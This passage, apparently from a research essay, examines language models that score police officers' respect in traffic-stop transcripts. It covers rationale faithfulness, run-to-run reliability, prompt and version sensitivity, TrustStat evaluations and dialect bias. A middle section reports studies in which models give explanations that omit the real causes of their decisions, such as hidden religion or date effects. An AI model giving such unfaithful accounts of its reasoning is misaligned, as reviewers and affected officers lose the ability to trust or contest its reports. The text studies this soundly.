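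The Los Angeles prompt includes the annotator's direct experience of the police or the justice system, which those datasets lacked. This experience may well predict how someone judges a traffic stop better than their age or education does. Researchers could check by training the model without any of one annotator's ratings, testing it on those ratings, and repeating this for every annotator. But the smallest group, people with arrest records, has only two annotators, so when one is left out, the model would have to learn about the group from the other.

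Until someone does this, it is safer to read the group scores as predictions about the particular annotators. If a department asks how "justice-system-impacted residents" would rate our stop, the model's score is close to a guess at how two annotators would rate it.

### Whether a stronger model would help

Qwen2.5-7B was a small model when it came out in 2024, and by late 2026 it is also old. But its weights are public, so researchers can run it on their own secure computers instead of sending confidential police transcripts to an outside company.

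No published test seems to measure how well the best 2026 models predict human ratings of respect in police stops. Mustafa and Husain tested newer models on British footage, but for identifying events, transcribing speech and labelling speakers. The Rochester project in *Towards AI-Driven Policing* used Llama 3.3, a much larger model than Qwen2.5-7B, to pick out politeness, reassurance and attempts at de-escalation in transcripts. That doesn't show that people would agree with the model's choices.

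The Los Angeles side experiment hints that larger models do better. When the models inferred ratings from human rationales, Llama 3.3 70B had an MAE of 0.40 for officers, compared with 0.46 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The difference is modest, but it might be larger on full transcripts, because a 15-minute transcript full of interruptions is much harder to read than a one-paragraph explanation.

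Some evidence also suggests that training on police data can matter more than model size. In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on transcripts of 1,350 police encounters from social media, so that it could play the civilian in training simulations for officers. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only a few examples in its prompt. But several of the measures reward similarity to what the real civilian said, which favours a model trained on such speech. Playing the civilian is also quite different from judging the officer.

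It would be easy to check whether a stronger model does better by giving a current one the same prompts and test stops, along with some of each annotator's earlier ratings. The rationales would probably improve more than the ratings, since part of each rating reflects things the annotators saw in the video.

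## What the model's written explanations show

Anyone who sees a rationale next to a score will probably take it as the reason for the score. But three different questions apply to a rationale:

- resemblance, or whether it reads like what a human annotator would write;
- accuracy, or whether the events it describes happened;
- faithfulness, or whether it gives the real cause of the model's rating.

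Researchers don't always distinguish explanations that reflect the model's computation from those that fit the evidence. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), for example, defines a faithful rationale as one supported by either the model's computation or the evidence given to the model. A rationale that describes the evidence accurately could therefore count as faithful even if the reasons it gives didn't cause the model's output.

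The rubric score for the Los Angeles model measures only how closely its rationales resemble the annotators'. After preference training, the model's rationale for the brake-light stop covered most of the annotator's points, and everything it described had happened. But the model may have given the stop a 4 because of "Drive safe", or because the annotator described in the prompt usually gives 4s. The second possibility is serious because the model's officer ratings were barely more accurate than constant guesses that ignore the transcript.

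The model also writes its rating before its rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the rating, although both may depend on the same parts of the transcript. The model learned from the reasons annotators gave for their own ratings. An annotator who saw a sneer on the video might write "he was dismissive", and the model could learn to write this about similar stops without seeing a sneer.

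### Guessing a rating from its rationale

In a side experiment, Golazizian and colleagues checked whether the annotators' rationales fit their ratings by having language models infer the ratings from redacted rationales. Given a few solved examples, the models inferred the exact rating about 60% of the time, and most of their errors were off by one point.

That isn't impressive by itself, because always guessing 4 would be right at least 60% of the time for the two annotators with a history of arrest or incarceration. The average errors, which are better evidence, ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 points for officers, compared with roughly 0.64 for constant guesses, so the rationales clearly contain information about the ratings.

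Two of the solved examples show why the guesses weren't better. One rationale describes a "very routine interaction" with an officer who was "a professional", and the rating was "very respectful". Another describes the officer as "professional and extremely helpful", but the rating was only "respectful". From the wording alone, most readers would probably guess that the second rating was higher.

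The test shows that people's rationales reflect how favourably they rated the officer. It doesn't show that their stated reasons caused their ratings, since people can judge first and look for reasons afterwards. It also doesn't test the model's own rationales. Even if those passed, that would only show that they were consistent with the model's ratings. If the model gave a 4 because this annotator usually does, then added mild praise to match, another model could easily guess the 4 from the rationale.

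### Unearned warmth

Golazizian and colleagues describe warmth as "commonly over-generated" in models' rationales, but they don't report how often models credited officers with warmth that annotators hadn't mentioned. Some of the rationales they screened for this problem came from the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning may not eliminate it.

Extra praise isn't always a mistake, because an annotator may notice that an officer was kind and not write it down. But warmth depends heavily on tone of voice, which the model doesn't have access to. A claim that an officer was warm is also harder to check than a claim that the officer explained the stop.

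A model can quote a line correctly and still read too much into it. For example, it could quote an officer's "Drive safe" accurately and wrongly conclude that the officer was friendly throughout. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a human researcher and an LLM picked the same quotes from interviews, but the LLM often overgeneralised their meaning. Quoting accurately may be easier than interpreting the quote. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) traced an LLM's quotes back to the original data and found them all there, although an earlier study had suggested that such quotes were fabricated.

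Preference training discourages this praise in the rationale, but the praised behavior may still affect the rating. In the worked example, the word "friendly" disappeared but the rating stayed at 4. If the officer's friendly goodbye raised the rating to 4, the new rationale is closer to the annotator's but less faithful to how the model reached its rating.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also found that a model's explanations can look more like people's without becoming more faithful to the model. They asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer about it. When the models first listed the words behind their answer, their edits overlapped more with evidence that people had marked as important, but didn't consistently succeed more often in changing the answer. On film reviews, the success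 rate fell from 94% to 83% for the largest Qwen2.5 model and rose from 65% to 81% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that the Los Angeles team started from. Without the listing step, the 7B model therefore failed to change its own answer about a third of the time, on texts much simpler than a traffic stop.

### Reasons that models leave out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer for 2,500 synthetic applications. Another LLM read a small sample of them and suggested details that might matter, such as religion. It then wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ only in one of these details. Claude gave its reasoning and a decision for each version.

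Claude approved applicants with minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

Some of those changes were probably random, and Claude had no reason to mention religion in explaining them. The reported effect and its statistical significance imply roughly 350 changed decisions, about 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. Random changes should go both ways equally, so religion probably accounts for at least the difference of about 90. Claude cited religion in only about 45 cases, so even if all of those were among the 90, it left religion out of about half of them.

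Religion came up in the other six models' reasoning too often for the researchers to count it as hidden. But a mention doesn't prove that the reasoning was honest, because the researchers counted a detail as cited even when the model called it irrelevant, as Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes did.

These models reasoned about the decision in writing rather than adding a sentence afterwards. Asking the Los Angeles model to write its rationale first would let the rationale influence the rating, but the rationale might still omit something that mattered.

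Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used a setup closer to the Los Angeles one. Six models chose the better of two texts and then gave a short reason. The researchers attached irrelevant labels to the texts, such as the year of writing, and swapped them to see whether the choice changed. On short stories, swapping "1950" and "2025" shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but the dates never appeared in its reasons.

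Across all labels, the models acknowledged the label 10% of the time when judging factual answers, but only 2% of the time when judging stories. This is worrying because rating respect is probably more like judging a story than checking a fact. However, labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect. The models are also fairly old, and each comparison used only 100 pairs of texts.

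An explanation that leaves something out can still be useful. For Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave five "predictor" models another model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The predictors then guessed its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of wrong guesses that the explanation fixes:

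share fixed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation eliminates 30% of their mistakes. Across the 18 models tested, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models contain some information about how they reach their own decisions.

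But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

This is good evidence against dismissing model explanations altogether, but it may not apply to the Los Angeles model. Mayne and colleagues tested general models explaining their own answers, while the Los Angeles model learned to reproduce other people's reasons.

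### Deleting the cited line

Researchers can test this model directly. They can delete the line that a rationale cites, run the model again and see whether the rating moves. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard formula:

effect of the cited text = score with the text − score without it

The standard version uses the probability of the model's original answer as the score. For a five-point scale, it is probably more useful to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. These invented figures show what might happen if the researchers deleted the officer's explanation of the brake light:

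| Rating | Full transcript | Explanation deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 10% |
| **Weighted average** | **3.9** | **3.7** |

The explanation made a difference of 0.2 points, but the most likely rating is still 4, so someone who looked only at the final number would miss this.

Whether 0.2 is a large change depends on how much the rating changes when the researchers delete other lines of similar length. If removing small talk also lowers the officer's rating by 0.2 points, the model may just be reacting to a shorter transcript. The direction of the change also matters, because if the interruption counted against the officer, deleting "Ma'am, the documents" should raise his rating.

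The test has some problems:

- A deletion can leave a strange conversation, with the driver responding to something nobody said. Rewriting the line often works better. For example, the researchers could change "License and registration" to "Good evening, could I see your license and registration?"
- Two lines can do the same job. If the officer explained the brake light twice, deleting either explanation might change nothing, so the researchers should also delete both together.
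- The same input can produce different ratings and explanations on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason why existing faithfulness tests don't suit LLMs. Averaging over many runs deals with much of the randomness, and with an open model like Qwen, researchers can read the probabilities directly.

The same approach can reveal causes missing from the rationale. Researchers could keep the transcript fixed and change only the description of the annotator. If this changed the rating more than deleting any line did, a rationale about only the officer's behaviour would omit the main cause. Golazizian and colleagues did not report either test.

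### How explanations affect reviewers

A fluent explanation can make a wrong score more convincing, so a person who reviews a flagged stop may miss the bad rationale behind it.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o. The explanations didn't make people noticeably more accurate, but they did make people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

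In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible answers to everyday questions were on a five-point scale. Some people first saw an LLM's argument for or against the answer. Arguments against an answer lowered the average rating by 0.94 points on one set of questions and 0.76 on the other. Arguments in favour barely changed the overall average, because they raised ratings of wrong answers but lowered ratings of right ones.

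If reviewers of police stops react similarly, a critical rationale could hurt an officer more than a favourable one would help. Even a shift half that size could move a stop across a review threshold. But rating everyday answers is quite different from watching a recording, and a reviewer who has seen the stop may be harder to persuade.

Explanations sometimes help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from a law school admission test were right 72.5% of the time with an LLM's explanation and 48.5% with its answer alone. But when the AI was wrong, they recovered from its mistake less than half the time. The explanations probably helped partly because people could check the argument against the question, which nobody can do with a prediction about an unknown student.

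A reviewer can only partly check the model's rationale for a respect rating. The recording shows whether the officer interrupted, but not whether the interruption should lower his score. Linking each claim to a moment in the recording should make checking easier. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), links to sources can reduce overreliance on AI, although few people inspect the evidence. A department can't assume that reviewers will click the links, which is one reason to have them rate the stop before they see the model's output.

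### When a rationale helps an officer contest a score

A rationale is most useful to an officer when it makes a specific claim about the recording. A general impression such as "He seemed dismissive" is much harder to disprove. If the transcription software garbles his explanation of the brake light as "All right, get out", as in the earlier example, the model might write, "He never explained the stop and ordered her out of the car." The officer can play the recording to prove both claims false. This helps him even if the rationale doesn't reflect how the model reached its rating, because the model was working from a bad transcript either way.

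Disproving a model's stated reason for a respect score may not change the score. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested explanations of rule-based decisions, such as whether a family qualifies for public housing. One family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. The model's explanation included only the assets. That explanation was true, but the family would still be refused if it reduced its assets and applied again.

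The study covered 20 LLMs. When an application was refused for several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason still left out something the applicant would have to change. Asking the models for every reason helped all the open models that had room to improve.

The officer in the brake-light stop could face the same problem. Suppose the model gives him a 3, the department reviews anything below 3.5, and the rationale mentions only that he opened with an order. He proves that the software missed his "Good evening", but the corrected transcript still gets a 3 because he interrupted the driver. With a full list of reasons, he would have known to address the interruption too. Unlike the housing rules, a respect model has no written conditions he can check himself, so he can't tell whether a correction matters unless the department runs the model again.

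## How reliable and valid the scores are

An officer's rating could change if the model is run again on the same transcript. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends checking any text that a model codes by repeating the same prompt, rewording it, and trying a different model. Almost none of the research on these checks used police transcripts. Most of it concerns essays, research papers and political texts, so it shows what can go wrong with a respect score but not how often it does.

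### The same stop, scored twice

In the earlier example, the model gave the officer in the brake-light stop a 4 with 60% probability, a 3 with 25% and a 5 with 15%. If it picked its rating at random with those probabilities, two runs would agree only about 45% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). If the department reviewed every stop rated below 3.5, it would review this stop in one run out of four.

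In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), a study of software communities, Gemini 2.5 Flash coded the same material ten times with the same prompt. Its agreement with human coding ranged from kappa 0.36 to 0.47. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek varied about half as much. Each kappa covers a whole batch of texts, so some changes in individual labels cancel out, and the labels may have varied more than the kappas did.

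Averaging repeated runs removes much of this randomness. *Introducing HALC* (2025) had two small models code 100 comments 50 times each, and found that a few repeats seemed to be enough. The weighted average calculated earlier needs no repeats, because it gives our stop a 3.9 every time. But the annotator gave the stop a 3, so the model's score would be 0.9 points too high every time.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found this combination of consistency and error in essay marking. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine met a common standard for consistency with a single run. But the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below.

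All twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation shows whether a model and a person tend to put essays in the same order, and it doesn't change if the model marks every essay down by the same amount. So a vendor that reports only a correlation with human ratings hasn't shown that a 3 from its software means the same as a 3 from a person.

### Reworded prompts and new versions

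Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different labels. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) measured agreement between such prompts and found significant variation in tasks that require interpretation, as rating respect does. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking guide, the models' order from harshest to most lenient barely changed for Portuguese essays but changed a lot for English ones.

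Removing even one sentence from a prompt can change a model's ratings. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), models reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One sentence in the prompt said that most submissions are rejected and told the model not to inflate or deflate its scores. Removing it raised the share of papers rated acceptable by 8 to 21 percentage points in the four models tested this way.

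Changing the model version had a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of a small set of papers acceptable, compared with 12% for Opus 5.5, released that September. Running either version a second time changed the rating of just one paper. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not eliminate the difference.

The rankings were more consistent. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they rated acceptable differed by 44 percentage points. If respect scores behave similarly, a new version would cause less trouble for a department that reviews its lowest-scoring stops each month than for one that reviews every stop below a fixed cutoff.

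Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and scores shifted in all five, by 19 to 133 points. Some newer models were harsher and some more lenient. The largest shift, 13% of the essay scale, would be about half a point on the five-point respect scale. A police chief who didn't know the vendor had updated its software might well blame the officers if scores fell by that much in a month.

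*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can change or replace the model behind a product name without involving the organisation that uses it. An earlier audit no longer describes the model in use, and no one can tell this from the audit itself. Departments can check for such changes by having each new version score a fixed set of old stops. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift needed about 100.

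This is less of a concern for the Los Angeles team, because it can keep its own copy of an open model. If the team moves to a newer model, training that model on the same human ratings should also bring its scores back towards the annotators' scale.

### "LLM hacking"

A researcher testing whether officers are more respectful after a training course has to choose a model and a prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such choices lead to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, including two on politeness. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups and compared the results with those from human labels.

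Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, which the Los Angeles team started from, did so 35% of the time. When the human labels showed no significant difference, Qwen's labels showed one 30% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, Qwen's labels missed it 34% of the time and reversed it 6%.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a small change in a borderline result could count as an error. Errors were most common near the threshold, though they also occurred with strong effects. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But within the Qwen2.5 family, the error rate was only about three percentage points lower for a model ten times larger.

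The freedom to choose models and prompts also makes it easy to cheat. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. This was still true for about 70% when only the seven best models were used. A department wanting to show that its training worked could try several prompts and publish the most flattering result, and outsiders would have almost no way to tell. To prevent this, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

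More recent evidence is more favourable. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models code the same texts. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts that people disagreed about, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both.

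Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, researchers shouldn't assume the person is right. They suggest having several models code each text and sending the texts they disagree on to people. For example, if three models gave the brake-light stop a 2, a 3 and a 4, that would be a good reason for someone to watch the footage.

However, these were yes-or-no questions with written rules, while the Los Angeles annotators used their own judgment on a five-point scale. As with the Oakland model, matching human agreement is a low standard when people often disagree. The two studies can both be right, because a model can agree with people on most texts and still give misleading results about a group if its few errors mostly go in one direction.

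### TrustStat in Dallas

TrustStat is probably the commercial tool with the most published testing. Its maker, Polis Solutions, has two former police officers among its co-founders. It analyses facial expressions, tone of voice and words, then rates the officer on the four parts of procedural justice. Its language markers for respect include apologies, greetings, thanks and the absence of swearing.

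In the Dallas study by Dolly, 66 people rated ten police videos: 30 community members, 13 police supervisors and 23 academics and graduate students. The three groups' median scores for procedural justice ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's median was 89.49. The differences were not statistically significant. According to the study's abstract, TrustStat's evaluations "aligned closely" with the human raters'.

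This does not prove that TrustStat agrees with people. A median ignores which video received which score, as these invented figures for five videos show:

| Video | Coders' score | Tool's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 120 |
| B | 80 | 100 |
| C | 90 | 90 |
| D | 100 | 80 |
| E | 120 | 60 |

Both columns have a median of 90, and the test used in Dallas would show no difference between them, even though the tool gives its best score to the officer people rated worst.

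Before comparing TrustStat's scores with the coders', the Dallas researchers also stretched the tool's scores, which originally ran from −0.02 to 0.26, to fit between the coders' lowest and highest scores. This was necessary to put both on one scale, but it guaranteed that the tool's scores would fall in the same range as the coders'. A department without its own human ratings would have no such range to use and would find it hard to interpret a raw score of 0.12.

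With only ten videos, the study could also easily have missed a real difference. To show that the tool and the coders agree, researchers would need to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then check whether the tool's and coders' scores for each video differ by no more than that.

Dolly reports that average scores were similar for most of the videos, which is better evidence than the medians. The largest disagreements were over two videos of people who seemed to be having a mental health crisis and said little or nothing to the officers. In one, TrustStat scored the officer 17.2 for participation, while the three groups of coders gave averages of 11.3 to 11.5. Participation had three questions, each answered from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 3 to 21. The gap is almost a third of that range.

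One possible reason is that TrustStat's markers for participation include greetings and the number of questions asked. An officer who keeps questioning someone too distressed to answer might therefore score well, although a person watching would see that the conversation was making no progress.

The ten videos were also easier to rate than most police footage. The researchers chose them to include both good and bad examples of procedural justice, and left out traffic stops, heavy accents and noisy recordings. The results are therefore weak evidence of how TrustStat would rate a stop beside a busy road.

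The report lists Polis staff among its authors. The National Policing Institute (2025), which ran the evaluation, has since partnered with Polis to offer police agencies two services that use TrustStat. The coding finished more than a year before the institute announced the partnership, so the partnership doesn't discredit the results, but it is a good reason for someone with no stake in TrustStat to test it.

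### TrustStat in Virginia Beach

A second test used footage from a randomised trial in Virginia Beach, in which some officers took a de-escalation course immediately and others waited a year. Human coders had already watched hundreds of clips and found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands. Trained officers also seemed more empathetic, though that result was marginal.

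*Artificial intelligence in police research* describes what happened when TrustStat scored the same footage without information about who had taken the course. These were its correlations with what the coders saw:

| Coders' observation | Respect | Calm | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated commands | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Tried to start a conversation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

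The directions of the correlations make sense, since officers who repeated commands got lower respect scores, but the correlations are weak. Even in the strongest, −0.38, repeated commands account for only about 14% of the variation in respect scores (0.38²). The scores could still be valid, because an officer can be disrespectful without repeating a command.

TrustStat's clarity score is harder to defend as a measure of good communication. It rose when officers gave more commands and fell when coders noted empathy. A department that rewarded officers for high clarity scores might therefore encourage them to give more commands and show less empathy.

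TrustStat scored trained officers higher for respect, calm and tone, which supported the trial's general conclusion that the course improved communication. It did not reproduce the coders' specific findings about conversation, commands and empathy. The coders had not measured respect, calm or tone, so their findings did not confirm TrustStat's results on those measures.

Polis also made the training course. If the company built the same idea of good policing into both products, officers who took the course could score higher just because they learned the habits that the software scores highly. The human coders' findings make it less likely that this is the whole explanation. But outsiders can't check, because Polis declined to explain exactly how TrustStat generates its scores, citing trade secrets.

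### An officer's average

The random error in an officer's average comes from more than the model's mistakes, because the officer may also happen to have had an unusually good or bad set of stops. The typical size of the combined error is:

random error = √(variation between stops² + model error²) ÷ √(number of stops)

Suppose one officer's true ratings typically vary by 0.8 points from stop to stop, and the model is typically off by 0.7. That is roughly in line with the errors Golazizian and colleagues report for Los Angeles. Suppose the model also rates this officer 0.2 points too low on every stop. The last column combines both kinds of error:

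| Stops | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Quadrupling the number of stops halves the random error. But after about a hundred stops, adding more barely reduces the total error, because the systematic error stays at 0.2.

A systematic error distorts comparisons between officers only if it affects some more than others. For example, an officer who works beside a noisy road may get a lower score because the software keeps missing his greetings. Errors like this partly cancel out in the average for a department with hundreds of officers, but not in one officer's average.

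Models may also avoid the ends of a scale. Guo's twenty models could rate papers from 1 to 4, but gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while humans did so in 60 of 72. A respect model that scored almost every stop near the middle of its scale would make a consistently rude officer look ordinary, and scoring more of that officer's stops would not correct the error.

Ranking officers makes random error a bigger problem. If 200 officers all had the same true average of 3.7 and a model scored 25 stops for each, the lowest officer's measured average would probably be around 3.1 by chance alone. That would look like a serious problem to a supervisor who looked only at the bottom of the list.

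Officers also get different kinds of stops. Suppose two officers both average 4.0 in stops without a search and 3.2 in stops with one. Searches make up 10% of the first officer's stops and 50% of the second's:

- **First officer:** 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 3.92
- **Second officer:** 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 3.60

The second officer looks 0.32 points less respectful, although the two behave equally well in each kind of stop. A fairer comparison would apply the same mix of stops to both. If searches made up 20% of each officer's stops, for example, both would average 3.84.

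This adjustment can go too far, because officers have some choice about whom they search. If the second officer searches people without good reason, treating those searches as part of a difficult assignment would excuse behaviour a supervisor should look at. It is safer to adjust for things the officer doesn't control, such as the district, the shift and whether a dispatcher sent them.

### Correcting a department's average

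The correction described earlier for transcription errors also works for the model's systematic error. People rate a random sample of stops, and the department subtracts the model's average error in that sample from the model's average score for all stops.

Suppose the model's ratings of a department's 30,000 stops average 3.9. People rate a random sample of 200 of those stops, and their ratings average 3.6, while the model's ratings of the same 200 average 3.8. The model's ratings are therefore about 0.2 points too high, and the corrected average for the department is 3.9 − 0.2 = 3.7.

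The model rated the sampled stops slightly lower than the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to include some worse stops than usual. The corrected figure allows for this, but the people's average of 3.6, which the department could use instead, does not.

How much the model adds depends on its accuracy. If human ratings typically vary by 0.8 points, 200 of them give a margin of error of about 0.11. Adding a model whose errors typically vary by 0.7 points lowers the margin only to about 0.10, the same as having people rate another 60 stops. If the model's errors varied by 0.4 points, the margin would be about 0.06, the same as having people rate 800 stops instead of 200. So a weak model saves very little work for a department that only wants a citywide average.

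The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities, so a department can't just reuse human ratings of the stops the model flagged. It also needs to repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

Comparing two averages takes a larger sample than estimating one. With 100 human-rated stops from each of two districts and the same model error of 0.7 points, the margin of error for the difference between the districts' average scores is about 0.19 points, so a real gap of 0.1 points would probably go undetected.

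Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested two more sophisticated corrections, including the one by Egami and colleagues described earlier. Both greatly reduced false findings, but they missed far more real differences than mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using only the human labels often worked better overall. A department that finds no significant difference after a correction should therefore also report the margin of error, since the difference may be too small for its sample to detect.

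Correcting a model's average score also leaves many individual scores wrong. With a pass mark of 600, Sunkavalli found that 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by one harsh model's score. Adjusting the model's scores with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%. But another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so the model still gave the wrong result for about one essay in four.

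## Demographic bias in the scores

Suppose a department's respect scores average 3.8 for stops of white drivers and 3.6 for stops of Black drivers. The equation used earlier for Oakland started from the gap in human ratings. Those ratings can be biased too, so this version starts from how officers actually treated drivers. Each gap is the white average minus the Black average:

measured gap = real gap in treatment + (average error for white drivers − average error for Black drivers)

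The error here is the difference between the score an officer received and the score his conduct deserved. People disagree about what score conduct deserves, but they can recognise bias without resolving that disagreement. For example, two annotators who disagree about how much an interruption matters can still agree that it should lower the officer's score by the same amount whoever he interrupts.

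These invented figures show how bias can create a gap or hide one:

| | White drivers | Black drivers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias invents a gap** | | | |
| Deserved average | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Average error | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Measured average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| **Bias hides a gap** | | | |
| Deserved average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Average error | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Measured average | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |

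Uneven transcription errors could cause the first case. The second could happen if officers' contempt for Black drivers showed only in their tone of voice.

The annotators and the language model can add errors too. The correction described earlier, which uses a random sample of human ratings, removes only the errors the model makes relative to those raters. If the raters are prejudiced and the model has learned the same prejudice, their ratings will agree and the prejudice will remain in the corrected scores.

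### Accents, cars and human ratings

In the Los Angeles regression described earlier, several apparent traits of officers and drivers went with higher or lower ratings for the officer:

| Apparent trait | Effect on the officer's rating | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officer had a foreign accent | −1.36 | −2.03 to −0.69 |
| Driver had a foreign accent | −0.34 | −0.58 to −0.11 |
| Driver was a woman | +0.28 | 0.11 to 0.46 |
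| Driver was short | +0.40 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Driver had a middle-class car, not a working-class one | +0.27 | 0.04 to 0.49 |

The regression can't show whether the first row reflects prejudice against accented officers or whether the other rows reflect how officers treat different drivers. Each rating combines what the officer did with how the annotator reacted to it, and there is no separate record of what the officer did.

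For example, officers may have been less patient with drivers who had foreign accents, or they may have repeated themselves and spoken louder to be understood, which annotators took for rudeness. Annotators may also have felt sorry for these drivers and judged the same conduct more harshly. Each of these explanations would produce the same −0.34. The car's effect could also come from searches, which went with lower ratings. If officers search working-class cars more often, drivers of those cars would have worse stops on average. Golazizian and colleagues don't list searches among the factors they controlled for.

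The estimated effect of an officer's accent is very large for a five-point scale, but it is probably based on very few officers. If ratings of similar stops typically vary by about 0.8 points, only about five independent ratings would produce an interval this wide.

Drivers' ratings were also 1.51 points lower when the officer had an accent. Simple prejudice against accented officers wouldn't explain this, since it should lower only the officer's rating. Perhaps misunderstandings frustrated both sides, drivers were rude to these officers, or a couple of stops went badly. Annotators might also have rated everyone lower when they found a conversation hard to follow.

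The regression also included the driver's apparent race, but the team doesn't report an effect of race on officer ratings, presumably because it wasn't statistically significant. Officers may still have treated drivers of different races differently. The difference could be too small for these data to detect, or annotators' prejudice could have cancelled it out.

The model can learn any prejudice in the ratings only through the transcript, which may contain unusual grammar, switches into Spanish, or words that the transcription software garbled. If annotators gave low ratings to stops with these features, the model could learn to do the same.

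### Dialect prejudice in language models

A language model can also be biased before anyone trains it on police stops. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues instead gave models tweets in African American English and the same tweets translated into Standard American English. They then compared which adjectives the models predicted would follow "A person who says this tends to be".

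The researchers tested 12 models from five families, the newest being GPT-4. In every family, "rude" was among the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable, such as "brilliant" and "passionate". Training on human feedback seemed to have improved the models' descriptions of Black people without clearly changing their associations with the dialect.

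In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English. No court would decide a case this way. The models are all old now, but more recent tests have found similar prejudice.

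Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which the Los Angeles team started from. One experiment used 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in the two dialects. Another changed only the name in a short self-introduction. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text, and the table shows how the share of yes answers changed, averaged across models:

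| Question | African American English instead of Standard | Black name instead of white |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 points | −1 point |
| Educated speaker? | −69 points | −2 points |
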